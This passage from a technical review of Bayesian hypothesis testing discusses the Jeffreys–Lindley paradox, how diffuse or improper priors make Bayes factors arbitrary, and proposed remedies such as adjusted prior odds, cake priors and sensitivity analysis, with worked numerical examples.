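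Another response is to limit the prior's width. James Berger and Julia Mortera, in the discussion of O'Hagan's paper, said that the essential problem in testing a normal mean is choosing a sensible prior variance. According to them, Jeffreys, whose own prior for this test was a proper Cauchy distribution, in effect recommended a prior variance equal to that of one observation.

In the same discussion Adrian Raftery also proposed an upper limit on the prior standard deviation. If the only observation were exactly 0, the Bayes factor for the null would be √(1 + K), which reaches √10 when the prior standard deviation is 3. On Jeffreys's scale that is the start of "substantial" evidence, and Raftery did not want one observation to count for so much. For a data set of Darwin's that O'Hagan had analysed, prior standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3 all favoured the simpler model, with Bayes factors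 of 3.9, 7.7 and 11.5. The largest is less than three times the smallest.

In the running example, the same three priors give B10 = 3.96, 2.20 and 1.49, so the probability of model 1 is 0.80, 0.69 and 0.60 respectively. This is much better than a range from 0.005 to 0.80. But the limit comes from Raftery's judgement about how much a single observation should be able to show. The limit also takes the standard deviation of one observation as the natural unit for θ, and we found no general reason for that in the previous section.

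### Two results under one name

Statisticians often call the effect of a wide prior the "Jeffreys–Lindley paradox". They also use the name for the effect of a large sample, which was the subject of Dennis Lindley's 1957 paper, *A Statistical Paradox*.

Lindley held z fixed and let the number of observations grow. The p-value depends only on z, so it stays the same, but the Bayes factor increasingly favours the null. In Robert's example, with prior variance K = 1, z = 1.96 and n = 16,818, a classical test rejects θ = 0 at the 5% level, while a Bayesian who started with equal odds gives θ = 0 a probability of 0.95. If the null was initially ten times as likely as the alternative, 164 observations are enough to reach the same probability.

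Jeffreys had noticed the disagreement in 1939, but thought that opposite decisions would be very rare. Lindley gave the null a positive probability and spread the rest uniformly over an interval of length I. In deriving the result he omitted the factor 1/I, which is the height of the uniform density. M. S. Bartlett corrected this in the same year. In this report's notation the corrected formula is

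B10 = (1/I) × √(2π/n) exp(z²/2).

Lindley's published version omits the 1/I, so it is the flat-prior formula with c = 1. The omission does not affect the result about n, because I stays fixed there. But Bartlett saw that the answer depends on I once 1/I is included. He remarked that making I infinite would give the "silly answer" that the null is certain.

Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, wants to keep the two results apart and calls the one about the prior "Bartlett's Anomaly". Lovric objects to Robert (1993), which defined the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox as the certain acceptance of a point null when the prior variance goes to infinity. Lovric points out that Lindley's formula contains no prior variance. Lovric is right about the history. Robert (2013) had already presented both readings and noted that Lindley never spelled out the difficulty with improper priors.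 Robert (2022), in *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses*, again treats the growing prior variance as a reformulation of the paradox.

The confusion also arises because n and K appear in the formula for B10 only as the product nK. If z stays at 2.5, B10 falls from 3.96 to 0.45 whether n rises from 25 to 2,500 with K = 1 or K rises from 1 to 100 with n = 25.

The two cases differ in practice because the analyst chooses K, whereas n is a property of the data. When n is large, z = 2.5 corresponds to a tiny estimate. With 2,500 observations the estimate is 0.05, which is closer to zero than most values drawn from an N(0, 1) prior. With 25 observations it is 0.5 whatever the value of K, so raising K to 100 changes only the prior. The two results therefore need different remedies. Lovric notes that methods that prevent a diffuse prior from favoring the null do not remove Lindley's disagreement,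 because it also occurs with a fixed proper prior.

Robert doubts that Lindley's result is a paradox. As the previous section explained, z does not stay at 1.96 as a sample grows, and the Bayes factor eventually picks the right model. Lindley's result therefore does not show that Bayes factors go wrong in large samples. A significance test and a Bayes factor can still disagree on an individual data set. With n = 16,818 and K = 1, every |z| between 1.96 and 3.12 is significant at the 5% level but gives a Bayes factor in favour of the null. When the null is true, nearly 5% of samples fall in this range.

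Lovric calculates how large a sample must be for a p-value of exactly α to coincide with a posterior probability of 1 − α for the null. With an N(0, 1) prior and α = 0.05, the answer is 16,816, in line with Robert's example. For α = 0.01, the paper's table gives 2.2 million, but the formula gives about 7.5 million. Lovric considers such samples ordinary in genomics or on social media and concludes that Jeffreys underestimated the problem.

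Lovric's own solution is to replace θ = 0 with an interval, |θ| ≤ δ, where δ is the smallest effect that matters scientifically. This resolves Lindley's paradox, provided that the classical statistician also tests whether the effect is negligible rather than whether it is zero. But the Bayes factor still depends on the width of the prior. In the running example, with δ = 0.1, a uniform prior inside the interval for model 0 and an N(0, 10⁴) prior outside it for model 1, B10 is 0.036, compared with 0.046 for the point null.

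The dependence does disappear if a single prior covers both hypotheses. Robert mentions this use of interval nulls in the 2022 paper. With one flat prior over all values of θ, the posterior probability that |θ| ≤ 0.1 is 0.021 for any c. But this is estimation again, and it assigns zero probability to θ = 0.

### Where the probability goes in the limit

The flat prior approximates a very wide normal prior well in estimation but badly in testing. Bioche and Druilhet (2016), in *Approximation of improper priors*, explain why by working out what a sequence of ever wider priors converges to.

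Their definition of convergence applies only to bounded ranges of θ and allows each prior in the sequence to be rescaled. Multiplying an N(0, K) prior by √(2πK) gives a density that tends to 1 at every θ as K grows, so the normal priors converge to the flat prior under this definition. The multipliers are harmless in estimation because they cancel.

In a test with equal prior odds, the full prior puts probability ½ on θ = 0 and spreads the other ½ according to N(0, K). As K grows, any bounded range contains less and less of the spread-out half. At K = 10⁶, the interval from 0.11 to 0.89, where the data place θ, has only 0.0003 of model 1's probability. In the limit, no bounded range contains any of that half, so the limiting prior is just a mass of ½ at zero. Its posterior has probability 1 at θ = 0, and Bioche and Druilhet prove that the posteriors from the proper priors converge to it.

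Multiplying the whole prior by √(2πK) would keep the density of the spread-out half near 1, but the mass at zero would then grow without limit as K increases. A point mass combined with a flat prior is therefore not the limit of these proper priors, unless the prior probability of the null shrinks as K grows. Under the wide normal priors, the posterior probability of the null tends to 1, whereas under the flat prior with c = 1 and a single observation it never exceeds the 0.285 mentioned earlier. Bioche and Druilhet see no paradox in this, because the two calculations use different priors.

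Their proof assumes that the likelihood vanishes far from the data, as the normal likelihood does. Without that assumption, widening the prior can have another effect. Their example, from earlier work by Dauxois and colleagues, compares three models for counts: the Poisson, the binomial and the negative binomial. The last two have an additional whole-number parameter, and when it is large they are nearly the same as the Poisson. Each model starts with probability 1/3, and the additional parameter has a uniform prior. As that prior is widened to cover more values, the posterior probability of each model tends to 1/3, whatever the data, because nearly all the prior mass lies where the three models make nearly the same predictions.

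Bioche and Druilhet also show that a prior does not need a large variance to approximate an improper one. For a positive parameter θ, some sequences of gamma distributions converge to the prior 1/θ while their variances shrink to zero. A common approximation to 1/θ is a gamma distribution with shape and rate both equal to a small number ε. Over the middle of its range, its density is roughly ε/θ, so it acts like the improper prior c/θ with c about equal to ε. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 barely affects an estimate from informative data, but it divides the marginal likelihood by about ten. If the parameter appears in only one of the models, the Bayes factor changes by the same factor.

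### A prior that is indifferent to the sample size

Fowlie (2020), in *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox*, looks for a prior under which the Bayes factor, like a p-value, depends only on z and not on n. The expected value of z is √n × θ, the true mean measured in standard errors, so the priors for θ and √n × θ should both stay the same when n changes. Among priors symmetric about zero, only c/|θ| satisfies this.

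That prior is improper, so the Bayes factor again contains an arbitrary constant. It also has infinite mass near zero, where the likelihood is positive, so the marginal likelihood is infinite for every data set. Fowlie therefore restricts the prior to values of |θ| between two limits a and b, keeping the shape 1/|θ| there. The truncated prior is proper, and the Bayes factor changes little with n as long as the estimate stays well inside the limits.

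The effect is considerable in the running example. Suppose a = 0.001 and b = 10, and z stays at 2.5:

| n | B10, cut-off prior | B10, N(0, 1) prior |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.96 | 3.96 |
| 2,500 | 1.71 | 0.45 |
| 250,000 | 1.42 | 0.046 |
| 25,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

In the last row the estimate is 0.0005, below a, and the null is favored after all. Fowlie accepts that this must eventually happen and describes the prior as delaying the paradox. For a real experiment with a limited sample, the delay may be all that matters.

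The limits a and b still need values, and the Bayes factor depends on them as it did on K. If b grows while a stays fixed, B10 tends to 0. If a shrinks while b stays fixed, B10 tends to 1. Fowlie widens both together, with a = 1/b, and shows that the Bayes factor then has a lower bound of 1/4, so widening the prior this way cannot make the null certain. The exact limit is 1/2, because half of the prior mass collapses onto θ = 0, where the two models are identical, and the other half goes to infinity, where the likelihood is zero. With equal prior odds, the null ends up with probability 2/3 whatever the data, which is as uninformative as certainty.

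### Sensitivity analysis in practice

Since no width is neutral, statisticians usually compute the Bayes factor under several priors and report how much it changes. In large models each new prior can require another long simulation, and work from 2026 has mostly tried to reduce this computation.

Hu and McEwen (2026), in *Efficient prior sensitivity analysis for Bayesian model comparison*, reuse the simulated parameter values from one run. Changing the prior doesn't change the likelihood, so they reweight each value by the ratio of the new prior density to the old one and recompute the marginal likelihood. Diagnostics show when the old values cover the new posterior too poorly. They test the method on the cosmological parameter r, which measures the strength of gravitational waves from the early universe relative to density fluctuations. For each of two new priors, a new run took more than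 1,000 processor hours, while reweighting took 10 minutes for one and 30 for the other.

A prior uniform in r from 0 to 1 gave a marginal likelihood about 20 times smaller than a prior uniform in log r over ten powers of ten. Cutting the logarithmic range to five powers of ten changed the marginal likelihood by less than a factor of two. Extending the range towards zero mostly adds values of r that the data cannot distinguish from r = 0, so it has little effect on the marginal likelihood. Fowlie's prior behaves similarly, probably for the same reason.

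Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios*, compute the Bayes factor as a continuous function of the prior's scale. They first calculate it in the usual way at one reference scale, then fit the model once more, treating the scale as an unknown with its own prior. The marginal likelihood at any scale is proportional to the posterior density of the scale divided by its prior density, so the second fit gives the Bayes factor at every other scale. The prior on the scale is used only for this computation, and the division removes its influence.

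Bartoš and colleagues regard the prior as part of the model, so changing the prior changes the question and should change the answer. They use the curve to check that modest changes in the prior do not overturn the conclusion. How useful this is depends on the data. In the running example, the curve starts at 1, rises to 5.5 at a prior standard deviation of 0.46, and falls below 1 at 4.5. The data therefore mildly favour model 1 for someone who knows that θ is unlikely to exceed 2, but someone who knows nothing about θ cannot draw a conclusion. If z were 4, the curve would stay above 1 until the prior standard deviation reached about 600, and most people could agree that the data favour model 1 without agreeing on a prior width.

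Averaging B10 over prior widths, instead of choosing one width, gives the Bayes factor for another proper prior, which is a mixture of the normal ones and has its own density near the estimate. The result still depends on the range of widths. If the prior standard deviation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some upper limit, the averaged B10 for the 25 observations is 4.2 when the limit is 1, 1.4 when it is 10, and 0.25 when it is 100.

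## Adjusting the models' prior probabilities to offset the constant

The previous sections mostly kept the prior odds at 1, so all the trouble came from the Bayes factor. But the posterior odds also depend on the prior odds, which the analyst is free to choose. With a flat prior in the running example,

posterior odds = prior odds × c × 11.4.

The constant c affects the posterior model probabilities only through its product with the prior odds. An analyst who sets c = 1 and uses equal prior odds gets a posterior probability of 0.92 for model 1. An analyst who sets c = 0.01 and uses prior odds of 100 to 1 for model 1 gets the same probability, and the two will agree on every other data set too. Several statisticians have therefore tried to choose prior odds that cancel the constant.

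### What the product means

The product of c and the prior odds is the weight the whole prior gives to a unit interval of θ, divided by the weight it gives to θ = 0. If the product is 1, "θ is between 0 and 1" has the same prior weight as "θ is exactly 0". A scientist could have an opinion about this comparison. *Joint Specification of Model Space and Parameter Space Prior Distributions* (Dellaportas, Forster and Ntzoufras, 2012) reports that Dawid proposed in 2011 to elicit the product by asking for the relative prior probabilities of particular sets of parameter values in different models.

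In the running example, a scientist might find θ = 0 as plausible as a value between −5 and 5. The product is then 0.1 and the posterior odds are 1.14. If the scientist finds θ = 0 only as plausible as a value between 0.4 and 0.6, the product is 5 and the posterior odds are 57. The scientist needs no view about values of θ in the hundreds, because the likelihood is negligible there, but does need one about moderate values, and people who use flat priors often say they have none. The methods below are attempts to set the product by rule instead.

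### Letting the null become less probable as the prior widens

Robert (1993), in *A Note on Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, starts from the effect described in the previous section, that a null hypothesis with a fixed prior probability always wins as the prior under model 1 widens. The remedy is to lower the null's prior probability at the same time. Take one observation x with variance 1, and a normal prior for θ with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The null gets the prior probability

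P(model 0) = 1 / (1 + √(2π) σ),

so the prior odds for model 1 are √(2π) σ. Multiplying by the Bayes factor gives

posterior odds = √(2π) × σ/√(1 + σ²) × exp((x²/2) × σ²/(1 + σ²)).

The prior odds grow in proportion to σ while the Bayes factor shrinks in proportion to 1/σ. Both fractions containing σ tend to 1, and the posterior probability of the null tends to

P(model 0 | x) = [1 + √(2π) exp(x²/2)]⁻¹.

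At x = 1.96 this is 1/(1 + 17.1), or about 0.055, close to the p-value of 0.05. Robert describes the answer as equivalent to the p-value for making decisions, but the two are close only in a limited range. At x = 1 the posterior probability is 0.195 and the p-value is 0.317, while at x = 4 they are 0.00013 and 0.00006. For large x the p-value is roughly 2/x times the posterior probability, so the two are similar near x = 2, the usual threshold for significance.

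The limit is the flat-prior answer for c = 1 and equal odds, which an earlier section worked out. The normal prior has density 1/(√(2π) σ) at zero, which is its implied constant when σ is large. The prior odds are the reciprocal of this density, so their product is 1 at every width. For the 25 observations of the running example, the same prior probabilities give:

| Prior standard deviation σ | P(model 0) before the data | B10 | P(model 0) after the data |
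|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.285 | 3.96 | 0.092 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.45 | 0.081 |
| 100 | 0.0040 | 0.046 | 0.081 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0046 | 0.081 |

The width of the prior no longer matters, but the value 0.081 depends on setting the product to 1, which brings back the problem of units. Suppose the observations are in metres and the prior standard deviation is 10 metres, so the null has prior probability 0.038. An analyst who works in centimetres puts σ = 1,000 into the same formula and gets a prior probability of 0.0004. B10 is 0.45 in both units, since a proper prior converts correctly between them, but the posterior probability of the null is 0.081 in metres and 0.0009 in centimetres.

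Twenty years later Robert called the construction flawed, for a related reason. The construction sets the prior probability of the null equal to the prior probability of model 1 times the prior density of model 1 at θ = 0. A density can take any value at a single point without changing the distribution, so the distribution does not determine the number the rule uses. Requiring the density to be continuous fixes that number, but, as Robert notes, the rule still equates two densities that refer to different measures, one for isolated points and one for lengths. If θ is measured in metres, for example, the rule equates a pure number with a number per metre.

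Robert also expects some Bayesians to object that the prior weight depends on the sample size, as it does if the single observation x stands for the sample mean measured in standard errors. That amounts to setting c to 1 per standard error, which gave odds of 57 for the running example. The null then has probability 0.017, closer to the p-value of 0.012, but, as before, no sample, however large, can make it more probable than the alternative.

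Despite these criticisms, Robert still holds that analysts should deal with improper priors by using their freedom to choose the prior weights. The 1993 rule is one way to do this.

### Three possible limits and a charge of incoherence

Villa and Walker (2015), in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, ask whether any choice of prior odds could make an infinitely wide prior work. Everything depends on the quantity

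m(σ) = prior odds / √(1 + σ²),

which for a wide prior is √(2π) times the product of the prior odds and the implied constant. They distinguish three cases as σ goes to infinity, and call them exhaustive:

- If m tends to 0, the posterior probability of the null tends to 1 whatever the data. Equal prior odds lead here.
- If m tends to a positive constant, the posterior probability of the null tends to a value between 0 and 1 that depends on the data. Robert's prior odds lead here, with the constant √(2π).
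- If m tends to infinity, the posterior probability of the null tends to 0 whatever the data.

The list is complete as long as m has a limit. A journal version, *On the mathematics of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox* (Villa and Walker, 2017), defines the cases by how fast the null's prior probability falls. It misprints the limit of m as infinity in the case that favours the null.

The data affect the posterior probabilities only if m tends to a positive constant as σ goes to infinity, but Villa and Walker reject that case as incoherent. It requires the prior probability of the null to go to zero. In the limit, the null has prior probability zero and positive posterior probability, which Bayes's theorem does not allow. They conclude that an infinite σ "simply does not work".

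The objection is weaker than it looks if σ is large but finite. At σ = 1,000 in the table, the data favour the null by a factor of about 220, so Bayes's theorem raises its probability from 0.0004 to 0.081. The contradiction appears only if one takes the limits of the prior and the posterior separately and expects the theorem to connect them. Under Bioche and Druilhet's notion of convergence, the whole prior, suitably rescaled, tends instead to a mass of 1 at θ = 0 plus a flat density of 1. This weighting has infinite total mass, so it gives the null a probability of zero only if one is willing to divide 1 by infinity. The next section takes up the harder question of whether it gives the null any probability at all.

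A more practical objection is that few people who test θ = 0 think it has a probability of 0.0004. The figure is so low only because the rule lowers the null's prior probability to match a very wide prior on θ.

### A finite width chosen from an error rate

Villa and Walker propose a finite σ instead, in two steps. They first set the prior probabilities by asking how much one would lose by discarding each model if it were true. They measure the loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another. Between a normal distribution with mean θ and one with mean 0, both with variance 1, the divergence is θ²/2, and its average over the prior is σ²/2. Discarding the null loses nothing, because model 1 contains it. They then translate these losses into probabilities on a logarithmic scale, which gives

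P(model 0) = 1 / (1 + exp(σ²/2)).

The second step is to choose σ. The analyst fixes αB, the posterior probability below which the null is rejected, and α, the allowed rate of rejecting a true null. Only one σ satisfies both. With α = αB = 0.05 and a single observation, σ is 2.11 and the null's prior probability is 0.097. If we treat z = 2.5 from the running example as that observation, the null's posterior probability is 0.019.

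For αB = 0.40 and 0.49, the paper gives σ = 0.51 and 0.15. It describes these as cases where α equals αB, but all three values of σ fit α = 0.05. The preprint gave 0.44 instead of 2.11, but 0.44 does not satisfy the preprint's equation.

The method gives a definite answer without an arbitrary prior width, but the analyst has to choose α and αB and accept both a normal prior centred on the null and the rule that turns losses into probabilities. That rule is very sensitive to σ. At σ = 5 the null starts with probability 0.000004, and an observation of exactly zero raises it only to 0.00002. The second step keeps σ away from such values, so the result depends mainly on the chosen error rate. The method also rejects a true null 5% of the time at every sample size, whereas an ordinary Bayes factor with a fixed prior selects the right model as the data accumulate.

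Villa and Walker accept most of this. They point out that, for a normal mean, both the Bayesian and the classical test reject when x² exceeds some threshold, so Bayesian reasoning "makes no contribution to this problem" beyond supplying the threshold. That is fair for a yes-or-no decision, but it does not help someone who wants to know how probable the null is, because the 0.019 reflects the chosen error rate as much as the data.

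### Prior probabilities that depend on the number of parameters

Dellaportas and colleagues extend the idea to models with any number of parameters. Their motive differs from Robert's. They want analysts to choose the width of a prior for estimation alone, and then set the model probabilities so that the width does not affect the model comparison.

The side effects appear when the estimate of θ is averaged over both models, counting it as 0 under model 0. With equal prior odds in the running example, the averaged estimate is 0.38 for a prior standard deviation of 1, 0.16 for 10 and 0.02 for 100. A wider prior should pull the estimate less towards zero, but here it pulls it more because model 0 gains probability. A narrow prior avoids this but can distort the parameter estimates within a model. In a regression of a windmill's electricity output on wind speed, also with 25 data points, Dellaportas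 and colleagues found that commonly used prior variances gave very different posterior distributions for the intercept and slope. The evidence for the effect of wind was so strong that the prior width hardly affected the choice of model.

Let s be the width of a model's prior, measured so that s = 1 carries as much information as one observation, and let d be the number of parameters. The marginal likelihood shrinks in proportion to 1/s^d as the prior widens. They therefore set

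P(model) ∝ p × s^d,

where p is a baseline weight that does not depend on the width. For a wide prior and equal baseline weights, the logarithm of each posterior probability is then, up to a common constant, the maximised log likelihood minus (d/2) ln n. This is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, a widely used score for comparing models. In the running example the posterior odds are exp(z²/2)/√n = 22.8/5 = 4.55, and the null has probability 0.18. The averaged estimate of θ is 0.41 for every large width.

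Because s is measured in units of information, changing metres to centimetres has no effect. This improves on Robert's rule, but the method still takes one observation as the natural unit. In models other than the normal one, the information in an observation usually depends on the unknown parameter, so the analyst has to evaluate it at the prior mean or estimate it from the data. Dellaportas and colleagues note that estimating it from the data is not fully Bayesian.

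The analyst must also choose the baseline weight p. The recommended default is equal weights, but another p can reproduce a different penalty for complexity. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) subtracts 1 per parameter from the log likelihood, where BIC subtracts (1/2) ln n. Choosing p to match AIC at n = 25 gives posterior odds of 8.4 in the running example. In terms of the flat prior, the product of c and the prior odds is 0.40 for BIC, 0.73 for AIC and 1 for Robert's rule. The prior odds offset the arbitrary constant, but the posterior odds now depend on p instead.

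Dellaportas and colleagues admit that it may seem "somewhat alien" to let a model's prior probability depend on the prior for its parameters, and especially to give a model a higher probability when we know less about its parameters. One of their several justifications, which extends Robert's argument, starts by giving every model the same prior probability of being true with its parameters close to their prior means. A wider prior puts less probability near those means, so the model as a whole needs a higher prior probability.

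Another derivation starts from an ordinary prior, with some probability on the null and the rest spread as N(0, 1), and flattens it by raising the whole prior to the power 1/s² and rescaling. This turns N(0, 1) into N(0, s²) and also changes the probabilities of the models. For large s, the odds for model 1 become √(2π) s, exactly Robert's value. The derivation is elegant, but it gives the same odds whatever probability the null had at the start, so it discards any real prior opinion about the null.

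### Cake priors

It is also possible to keep the prior odds at 1 and let the widths compensate for each other. Ormerod, Stewart and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors*, call their version "cake priors", because it is meant to let people have diffuse priors and still get sensible tests. If a model has d parameters, its prior variances are proportional to h^(1/d), where h is the same for all models. A model with more parameters gets a narrower prior for each of them, and the factors of h cancel from the Bayes factor. Letting h go to infinity then gives

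2 ln B10 = (likelihood ratio statistic) − ν ln n,

where ν is the difference in the number of parameters. This is again the BIC.

The running example needs an extra step because model 0 has no parameters, so 1/d is undefined. Ormerod and colleagues add an imaginary second sample of the same size, with its own unknown mean, to both models. Model 0 then has one parameter and model 1 has two. With h = 10⁸, the prior standard deviation is 10,000 for the imaginary mean under model 0, and 100 for both means under model 1. On the real data, model 1 is penalized for its wide prior, as any model would be, and B10 = 0.0455. On the imaginary data, model 0 has the wider prior, and its marginal likelihood is 100 times smaller than model 1's. Multiplying the two gives an overall Bayes factor of 4.55 in favor of model 1.

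The imaginary sample supposedly has the same distribution under both models, but the priors for its mean differ, and this difference raises the probability of model 1. If the imaginary mean had the same prior in both models, that prior would cancel and the result would again be 0.0455. So the method depends on the rule for matching the widths, and nobody's beliefs about θ justify that rule.

Ormerod and colleagues acknowledge that some arbitrariness remains. The variances could equally well grow as (D h)^(1/d), with a different D for each model, which would add a constant Δ to the formula for 2 ln B10. They do not believe that the model or the data can determine Δ. They set it to zero for reasons of convenience and convention: this gives the simplest formula, two models with equally many parameters are then compared by likelihood alone, and other authors do not use different constants for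 different models. With Δ = ln 2π, or 1.84, B10 would be 11.4, the flat-prior value for c = 1.

They interpret Δ as a trade-off between type I and type II errors. With Δ = 0, the test at n = 25 prefers model 1 whenever |z| exceeds 1.79, which happens in about 7% of samples when the null is true, and from n = 47 onwards the test is stricter than the usual 5% test. At any given sample size, a suitable Δ makes it identical to the 5% test.

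### Choosing weight and width together in clinical trials

The same problem arises when a new clinical trial has few control patients and the statisticians want to use data on controls from earlier trials. A popular method gives the control group's mean response a mixture of two priors: an informative distribution based on the historical data, and a wide "robust" distribution in case those data are misleading. The weight on the historical part is like the prior probability of a model. Bayes's theorem updates this weight using the new data, and the updated weight determines how much the analysis borrows from the earlier trials.

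Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2026), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, show that if the weight is fixed and the wide part becomes ever wider, the historical data end up with weight 1 however badly they conflict with the new controls. For this reason statisticians usually give the wide part the variance of a single observation. Ratta and colleagues argue that the weight and the variance should be chosen together. Let Ω be the prior odds for the historical part, and R the ratio of the standard deviations with which the wide and the historical parts predict the new control mean. For a very wide part, the posterior odds for the historical part are

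Ω × R × exp(−d²/(2v²)),

where d is the difference between the new control mean and the historical one, and v is the standard deviation of the historical part's prediction. Every combination with the same Ω × R borrows in the same way. The paper prints this quantity as Ω/R, but its numerical results agree with the product.

They test this on a hypothetical trial with 150 treated patients, 50 controls and historical data equivalent to 100 patients. The table shows three of their combinations, all with Ω × R = 5.83. Drift is the true difference between the new and historical control means, in standard deviations of one patient's response. The target false-positive rate is 5%.

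| Weight on historical data | Variance of the wide part | Highest false-positive rate, drift within ±5 | False-positive rate, drift 50 | Power with no drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.168 | 0.99 | 0.803 |
| 0.335 | 4 | 0.166 | 0.26 | 0.802 |
| 0.112 | 64 | 0.165 | 0.06 | 0.802 |

Without borrowing, the power would be 0.60. Under realistic drifts the three priors are practically interchangeable, although one appears to express 50% confidence in the historical data and another only 11%. The wide versions perform better at a drift of 50 standard deviations, which is unlikely in any real trial. They are also less sensitive to where the wide part is centred.

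The prior weight on the historical data means little on its own, so Ratta and colleagues suggest deriving it from clinicians' judgment of how far the new controls would have to be from the historical mean for them to be exactly undecided about whether the old data are relevant. They set the standard deviation of the wide part to 1,000 times that of a single response. If the clinicians' answer in this trial were 0.3, the prior weight would be 0.0008, and the weight would rise to 0.82 if the new controls matched the old ones.

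The same question works for the running example. An analyst who would be undecided between the models at a sample mean of 0.4, where z = 2, has fixed the product of c and the prior odds at 0.27. The observed mean of 0.5 then gives posterior odds of e^1.125 ≈ 3.1 for model 1. I find this the most usable form of the adjustment, because it asks about something observable and the answer is in the units of the data. But the answer has to be specific to the sample size. Someone who says "z = 2" at every sample size is making c grow with √n, and the posterior probability of a true null then no longer approaches 1 as n increases.

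### Default probabilities when there are many models

All of these methods let the analyst set the prior odds, and most of them start from equal odds or equal baseline weights. With many models, the neutral starting point is unclear. In variable selection, each of k candidate variables may be in or out of a regression, which gives 2^k models. *On Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection* (Berger, García-Donato and Pericchi, 2026) compares eight rules for assigning prior probabilities to these models. The Bayes factors it uses contain no arbitrary constant, so only the prior probabilities are in question.

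Giving every model the same prior probability implies that about half of the variables matter, even though it seems neutral. With a million genes, it puts probability 0.95 on between 499,000 and 501,000 of them being influential. Jeffreys suggested giving each possible number of variables the same total probability and dividing it equally among the models of that size. In a study of 4,088 genes, this rule gave one gene a posterior probability of 0.97 and 97% of the genes less than 0.005, whereas under equal model probabilities most genes stayed near 0.5.

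A weakness of Jeffreys's rule is that it gives the model with all the variables as much prior probability as the model with none. In a study of childhood obesity with 47 possible variables, the full model came out as the most probable, which Berger and colleagues consider incompatible with scientists' prior beliefs.

The other six rules favour smaller models to varying degrees, and they differ even when there is only one variable. Four of the eight rules give the null a prior probability of 1/2, three give it 2/3 and one gives it 0.78. If B10 is 4.55, as with the BIC in the running example, the null's posterior probabilities are 0.18, 0.31 and 0.44 respectively.

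Berger and colleagues had hoped to recommend one rule for general use but were "not able to arrive at a definitive conclusion". They advise against equal probabilities, Jeffreys's rule, and a third rule that nearly rules out all but the smallest models. The choice among the remaining five depends on how strongly the analyst wants to penalise large models, and on whether a variable should become less likely to matter as more candidates are added. They think it should if many of the candidates are "junk", and perhaps not if there is a scientific reason for including each one.

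## Whether a model with an improper prior can have a probability

The methods in the previous section adjust the models' prior odds, so they assume that each model has a prior probability. When the Royal Statistical Society discussed O'Hagan's paper in 1994, Dennis Lindley argued that a statistician who gives a parameter an improper prior cannot also give a probability to the model that contains it. If Lindley is right, the formula "posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds" fails whatever the value of c, because the prior odds do not exist.

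### Lindley's argument

Lindley imagined a scientist who has an observation from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and wants to know whether θ is negative or positive. A statistician treats "θ is negative" and "θ is positive" as two models and reports a probability for each, using O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor. This method, explained in a later section, uses a fraction of the likelihood to make flat priors proper and the rest to compare the models. Later the scientist notices that the flat prior also gives an ordinary posterior distribution for θ. The probability that θ is positive under this posterior differs from the one the statistician reported.

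Lindley gave no numbers, but the running example provides some. Under the flat posterior, θ is positive with probability 0.994, or odds of 160 to 1. The fractional Bayes factor is only 71 with the fraction 1/25, which O'Hagan recommends when robustness is not a concern. With equal prior probabilities, the probability that θ is negative is then 0.014 instead of 0.006. The mismatch is much worse with a single observation, as in Lindley's story. The recommended fraction is then 1, so the whole likelihood is used to make the priors proper, and each sign gets probability ½ whatever the observation.

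Lindley traced the conflict to the flat prior, in four steps:

1. A flat prior gives each set of parameter values a weight, which for an interval is its length. If a set B has finite weight, the probability of A given B is the weight of their overlap divided by the weight of B. The arbitrary constant cancels.
2. These conditional probabilities are all that the prior provides.
3. An unconditional probability that θ is positive would require B to be the whole line, which has infinite weight. One can only approach it through larger and larger sets. Let B run from −n to pn, for some positive number p. Positive values take up pn of its length (1 + p)n, so the probability that θ is positive is p/(1 + p) for every n. As n grows, B fills the whole line, and a suitable p produces any limit between 0 and 1.
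4. The flat prior therefore gives no probability that θ is positive, and a statistician who states one, by calling it the probability of a model, is being incoherent.

Lindley concluded that nobody can coherently assign "both improper priors and a probability for the model", and added that almost all the papers O'Hagan cited assign both. He proposed asking what θ means to the scientist and using the scientist's own prior, which he thought would never be improper.

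### How far the argument reaches

The third step is correct but has a limited effect. The table shows it applied to the 25 observations, with n large enough for the interval to cover the likelihood.

| p | Prior probability that θ > 0 | Bayes factor for θ > 0 against θ < 0 | Posterior probability that θ > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.1 | 1,440 | 0.994 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 160 | 0.994 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 17.8 | 0.994 |

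The prior odds are p, and the Bayes factor is 160/p because making the positive half p times as long divides its density by p. Their product, the posterior odds, is 160 in every row. Lindley's argument therefore rules out the prior probability and the Bayes factor in this example, but not the posterior probability, which is what the scientist wanted.

The fourth step needs an assumption that Lindley did not state. A prior that provides no probability for "θ is positive" does not obviously forbid one, so the statistician might add the value ½ as extra information. This leads to a contradiction only under the usual axiom of countable additivity, which says that the probabilities of an infinite sequence of separate events add up to the probability of their union. The positive half-line can be divided into the intervals from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on, and a flat prior has to give each interval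 the same probability q. The sum is infinite if q is positive and zero if q is zero, so it can never be ½. The same reasoning applies to model 1 in the running example, whose probability of ½ would have to be spread evenly over the whole line. Some theories of probability drop countable additivity and allow a flat prior to be combined with a probability of ½, but they lead to a different difficulty, described at the end of this section.

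O'Hagan answered that the sign of θ is not a suitable problem for model comparison. He argued that unless there is reason to hold very different prior beliefs about positive and negative values, both "models" belong to one wider model with a continuous, meaningful parameter, which the scientist should estimate. This is good advice, but it doesn't explain why the fractional method gives a worse answer when somebody does use it here. It also concedes a lot, because O'Hagan says much the same about sharp null hypotheses such as θ = 0.

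Suppose the two signs correspond to rival theories, one predicting attraction and the other repulsion. Each theory then has its own flat prior on its own half-line, with constants c₊ and c₋. The odds become 160 × c₊/c₋ times the scientist's prior odds, and the flat priors do not determine the ratio c₊/c₋. The direct estimate of 0.994 used one flat density on both sides of zero, which assumes that the constants are equal.

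### One measure over all the models

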